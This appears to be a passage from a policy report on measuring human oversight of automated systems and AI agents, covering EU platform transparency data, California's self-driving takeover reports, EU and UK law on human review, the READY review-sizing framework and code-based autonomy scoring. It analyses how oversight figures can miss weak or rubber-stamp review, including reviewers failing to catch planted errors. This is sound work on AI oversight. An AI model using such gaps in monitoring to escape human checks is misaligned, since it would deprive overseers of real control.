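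The templates also cover how well automated systems perform. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Recall is normally the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. A system with 0.15% recall would miss nearly all of them and be of little use, so YouTube probably calculated that figure differently.

*Automated Transparency* (2024) attributes some of these problems to the database's structure, which gives platforms a lot of discretion. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that platforms still relied on vague categories and seldom filled in optional fields. Enforcement may help. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X partly because of contradictions in X's data.

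Still, researchers could find these contradictions only because the platforms had to report the same decisions twice in a common format, and nobody can check Dynatrace's 69% figure that way.

### California's reports of human takeovers

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report "disengagements". The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company reported its disengagements and autonomous miles once a year, so anyone could calculate its rate of disengagements per mile. In 2019, the company with the lowest rate had 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

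The definition left companies to judge whether safety had required a takeover, and that judgment can change the figures. In a Munich field test, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026, *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*) drove a research vehicle for 236 km and recorded 30 takeovers. They checked the vehicle's data for the cause of each one, and in six cases found no fault in the system and concluded that the driver had been too cautious. The vehicle averaged 7.9 km between takeovers counting all 30, and 9.8 km without those six.

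According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers in California made the same kind of exclusion by choosing not to report manual takeovers that they considered unnecessary. A company that did this could look 25% better than a competitor with the same car and the same drivers. The exclusion may be reasonable, because a nervous driver's takeover is weak evidence about the car, but the figures are comparable only if every company makes the same exclusion.

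The reports also varied in format and detail. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, Tesla said in the first round that it had no disengagements and provided no other data. Sinha, Chand and colleagues spent more than three months turning the reports for 2014 to 2019 into usable spreadsheets for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021), partly because some manufacturers had submitted handwritten forms. Some companies gave only totals, without a record of each takeover.

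Companies also drove in different places, which is a bigger difficulty. A driver has fewer reasons to step in on a quiet motorway than in central San Francisco, just as staff have fewer reasons to check an agent that handles low-risk payments. Skokan and Mareček (2025), in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, found that reported disengagements fell while companies drove further. They thought the technology might have improved, but concluded that differences in driving conditions and reporting practices limited direct comparison between manufacturers.

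The rule also excluded much of the driving. It covered testing on California's public roads, but not commercial service, simulation or tests in other states. All companies together reported just over 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company's takeovers could therefore disappear from the public record once it moved from testing to carrying paying passengers.

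Claims Journal (2020) quotes criticism of the figures from two companies. Waymo said the metric did not distinguish its performance from that of others, and Cruise's co-founder called the report "woefully inadequate" for most purposes. Both companies had an interest in how the public read the numbers, but the regulator agreed with them about comparisons. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the latest annual reports, states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

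The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that no longer require companies to report disengagements. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV explains that commenters wanted to avoid reporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety.

In both testing and commercial service, companies must now report miles travelled, takeovers in response to a system failure, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. They must also report hard braking during testing. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) notes that some provisions take effect in stages. The rules may also be challenged in court, because a trade union has promised legal action, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*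 (2026).

The new rule is probably better for finding faults, but it measures human intervention less completely. For example, it would exclude the six cautious takeovers in Munich. It also still requires judgement, because it defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the car from "reliably" doing its part of the driving. Anyone who combined the old takeover figures with the new ones would see a fall caused by the change in definition.

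### Which problems a shared definition solved

| Condition for a fair comparison | EU database | California's takeover reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firms count the same kind of thing | Yes, restrictions on content or accounts | Yes, takeovers and miles |
| Firms apply the definition in the same way | No, and some contradict their own reports | No, some left out takeovers they thought unnecessary |
| The figures cover all the relevant work | No, they leave out content that stays up | No, they left out commercial service |
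| Firms do similar work | No | No |
| The figures show how well people did their part | No | No |

A shared definition therefore gave researchers a common unit and public data, which most figures on AI agents lack. Standardising by task mix could adjust for some differences in the work, but only if the rule also made firms report each kind of task separately. Solving the other problems requires outside checks on how each firm applies the labels, and tests of how many errors people catch.

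Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring can be accurate but still unfit for ranking firms. They propose an "evaluation contract" that sets out the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone makes it. The contract covers the ability being assessed, the outcome measured, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what the system is compared with.

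A contract for two shops that use AI agents to handle refunds might have each shop report the share of wrong refunds under £100 in March that staff stopped before payment. It would also require both shops to log every refund and have the same outside auditor decide which ones were wrong. Such a contract would rule out most of the comparisons that readers are tempted to make with current figures, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

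### What the law asks about human checks

Current law on AI decisions deals more with whether human oversight is real than with how often it happens. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

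The article does require a specific check for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. That amounts to a compulsory validation rate of 100% for those matches, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish the rate.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 14 requires firms to have oversight in place but not to report how often people use it.

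Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. A rejected borrower might learn that a person had reviewed her case. But the lender gives the explanation only to her, and it doesn't show how many other cases people reviewed.

Data protection law applies a different test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under European regulators' guidance, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data.

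The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar idea. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

These tests apply to individual decisions. In the example of the lender, staff sign off all 3,000 refusals but examine only 300. The other 2,700 would probably count as solely automated in both the EU and the UK, even though a person approved them. A regulator who investigated could calculate a 10% validation rate for refusals, but these provisions do not require the lender to calculate or publish it.

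None of these laws requires a firm to publish a validation rate. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because it makes platforms publish labels that others can use to calculate a rate of automation. But it covers only content moderation, and no equivalent rule covers an agent that pays invoices.

### READY: how much review does an agent need?

Researchers have proposed ways to compare agents that don't depend on firms' own reports. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from the result that a firm needs and work out how much human review it would take to get there. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), works as follows when people review an agent's finished work:

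1. The evaluator runs the agent on a set of representative cases and records whether each result is right and how confident the agent says it is.
2. Using half of the cases, the evaluator tries different confidence thresholds. Results at or above the threshold go out without review, and a person reviews the rest.
3. The evaluator picks the cheapest threshold that meets a target for reliability, with a margin for safety.
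4. The evaluator fixes that threshold and tests it on the other half of the cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence limit for its reliability is still at or above the target.
5. The evaluator reports reliability, the share of cases needing review and the cost together.

Reliability here belongs to the agent and its reviewers as a team:

reliability = (share released without review × share of those that are right) + (share reviewed × share of those that end up right)

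Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits. In one type of audit, the agent has to work out from hospital records whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 performed almost identically, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%.

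This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. If each review cost £20, the difference would be £1,920 for every 1,000 cases. But some of the differences between systems may come from how finely they state their confidence. One system used only five values across all its cases, which leaves few thresholds to choose from, so it may have to send more cases to review than the target requires.

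READY makes these percentages comparable because both systems were tested on the same cases, with the same definition of a right answer and the same target. Different firms' ordinary validation rates share none of these. READY also records the versions of the agent, the tasks and the scoring rules, and requires a new test after a material change to the agent or the tasks. That would prevent some of the false trends caused by new tasks and settings.

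The main weakness of this test is that nobody measured how well the human reviewers performed. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases. It releases 600 without review, and 480 of those are right. People review the other 400, of which the agent had got 200 right.

| Share of the agent's errors that reviewers correct | Reviewed cases that end up right | Overall reliability |
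|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360 of 400 (90%) | 84% |
| 20% | 240 of 400 (60%) | 72% |

Both rows have a review rate of 40%, but only the first meets a target of 76%. The second row is plausible, given how much people missed in *Looks Fine to Me* and in Anthropic's test with planted commands.

READY partly deals with this by reporting the lowest success rate for reviewed cases at which the agent would still qualify. In the example, that rate is 70%, ignoring sampling error. A firm could then plant errors to test whether its own staff reach it. Evaluators can also use measured results from reviewers where they have them.

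The published figures come from one kind of work and one rule for choosing what to review. When people step in while an agent is working, they change what it does next, so an evaluator would have to run or simulate each such arrangement separately. A READY result measures how much review an agent needs under test conditions, so a firm could publish a requirement of 30% and have its staff review 5%.

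### Scoring oversight from an agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose assessing an agent by reading the code that connects its language model to tools and determines when it stops to consult a person. Their method doesn't require running the agent or collecting logs. They tried it on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents.

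Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily someone can see what it is doing. For each attribute, they looked for particular settings in the code. The one for human involvement is called `human_input_mode`:

| Setting | What the agent does | Autonomy score |
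|---|---|---|
| `ALWAYS` | Asks for a person's input after every step | Lower |
| `TERMINATE`, or a mixture of settings | Consults a person about when to stop | Middle |
| `NEVER` | Never waits for a person's input | Higher |

Seven of the ten applications scored as higher autonomy on this attribute, one as middle and two as lower. Users could still read the results afterwards, so a higher-autonomy score doesn't mean that people checked nothing.

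The scorers agreed fairly well on human involvement, with a kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on the actions an application can take, with a kappa of only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to spot.

At least one pair of scores is hard to reconcile with the rules. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one agent that requires a person and others that don't. By the table above, both are mixtures and should score as middle, but Dream Team scored as higher autonomy and GraphRAG as lower. A regulator using such scores would need clearer rules for applications with several agents.

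The method does let researchers compare the opportunities for human input that developers have built into their agents. It is inexpensive, agents cannot do harm during the test, and it could cover thousands of public projects. It also shows the influence of default settings, since most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight.

The code doesn't show what people do with that opportunity. An agent set to `ALWAYS` may carry on after a delay if nobody answers and its developer has given it an automatic reply. A user who presses Enter at every prompt has the same setting as one who reads every step. Some of the ten applications are also platforms on which users build their own agents, so a user's choices can matter more than the code the researchers read. The method also requires access to the code, which most firms keep private.

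Cihon and colleagues themselves raise another problem when they ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. A click that opens a menu and one that sends £9,000 to a supplier would need different scores, even though the setting for human input is the same for both.
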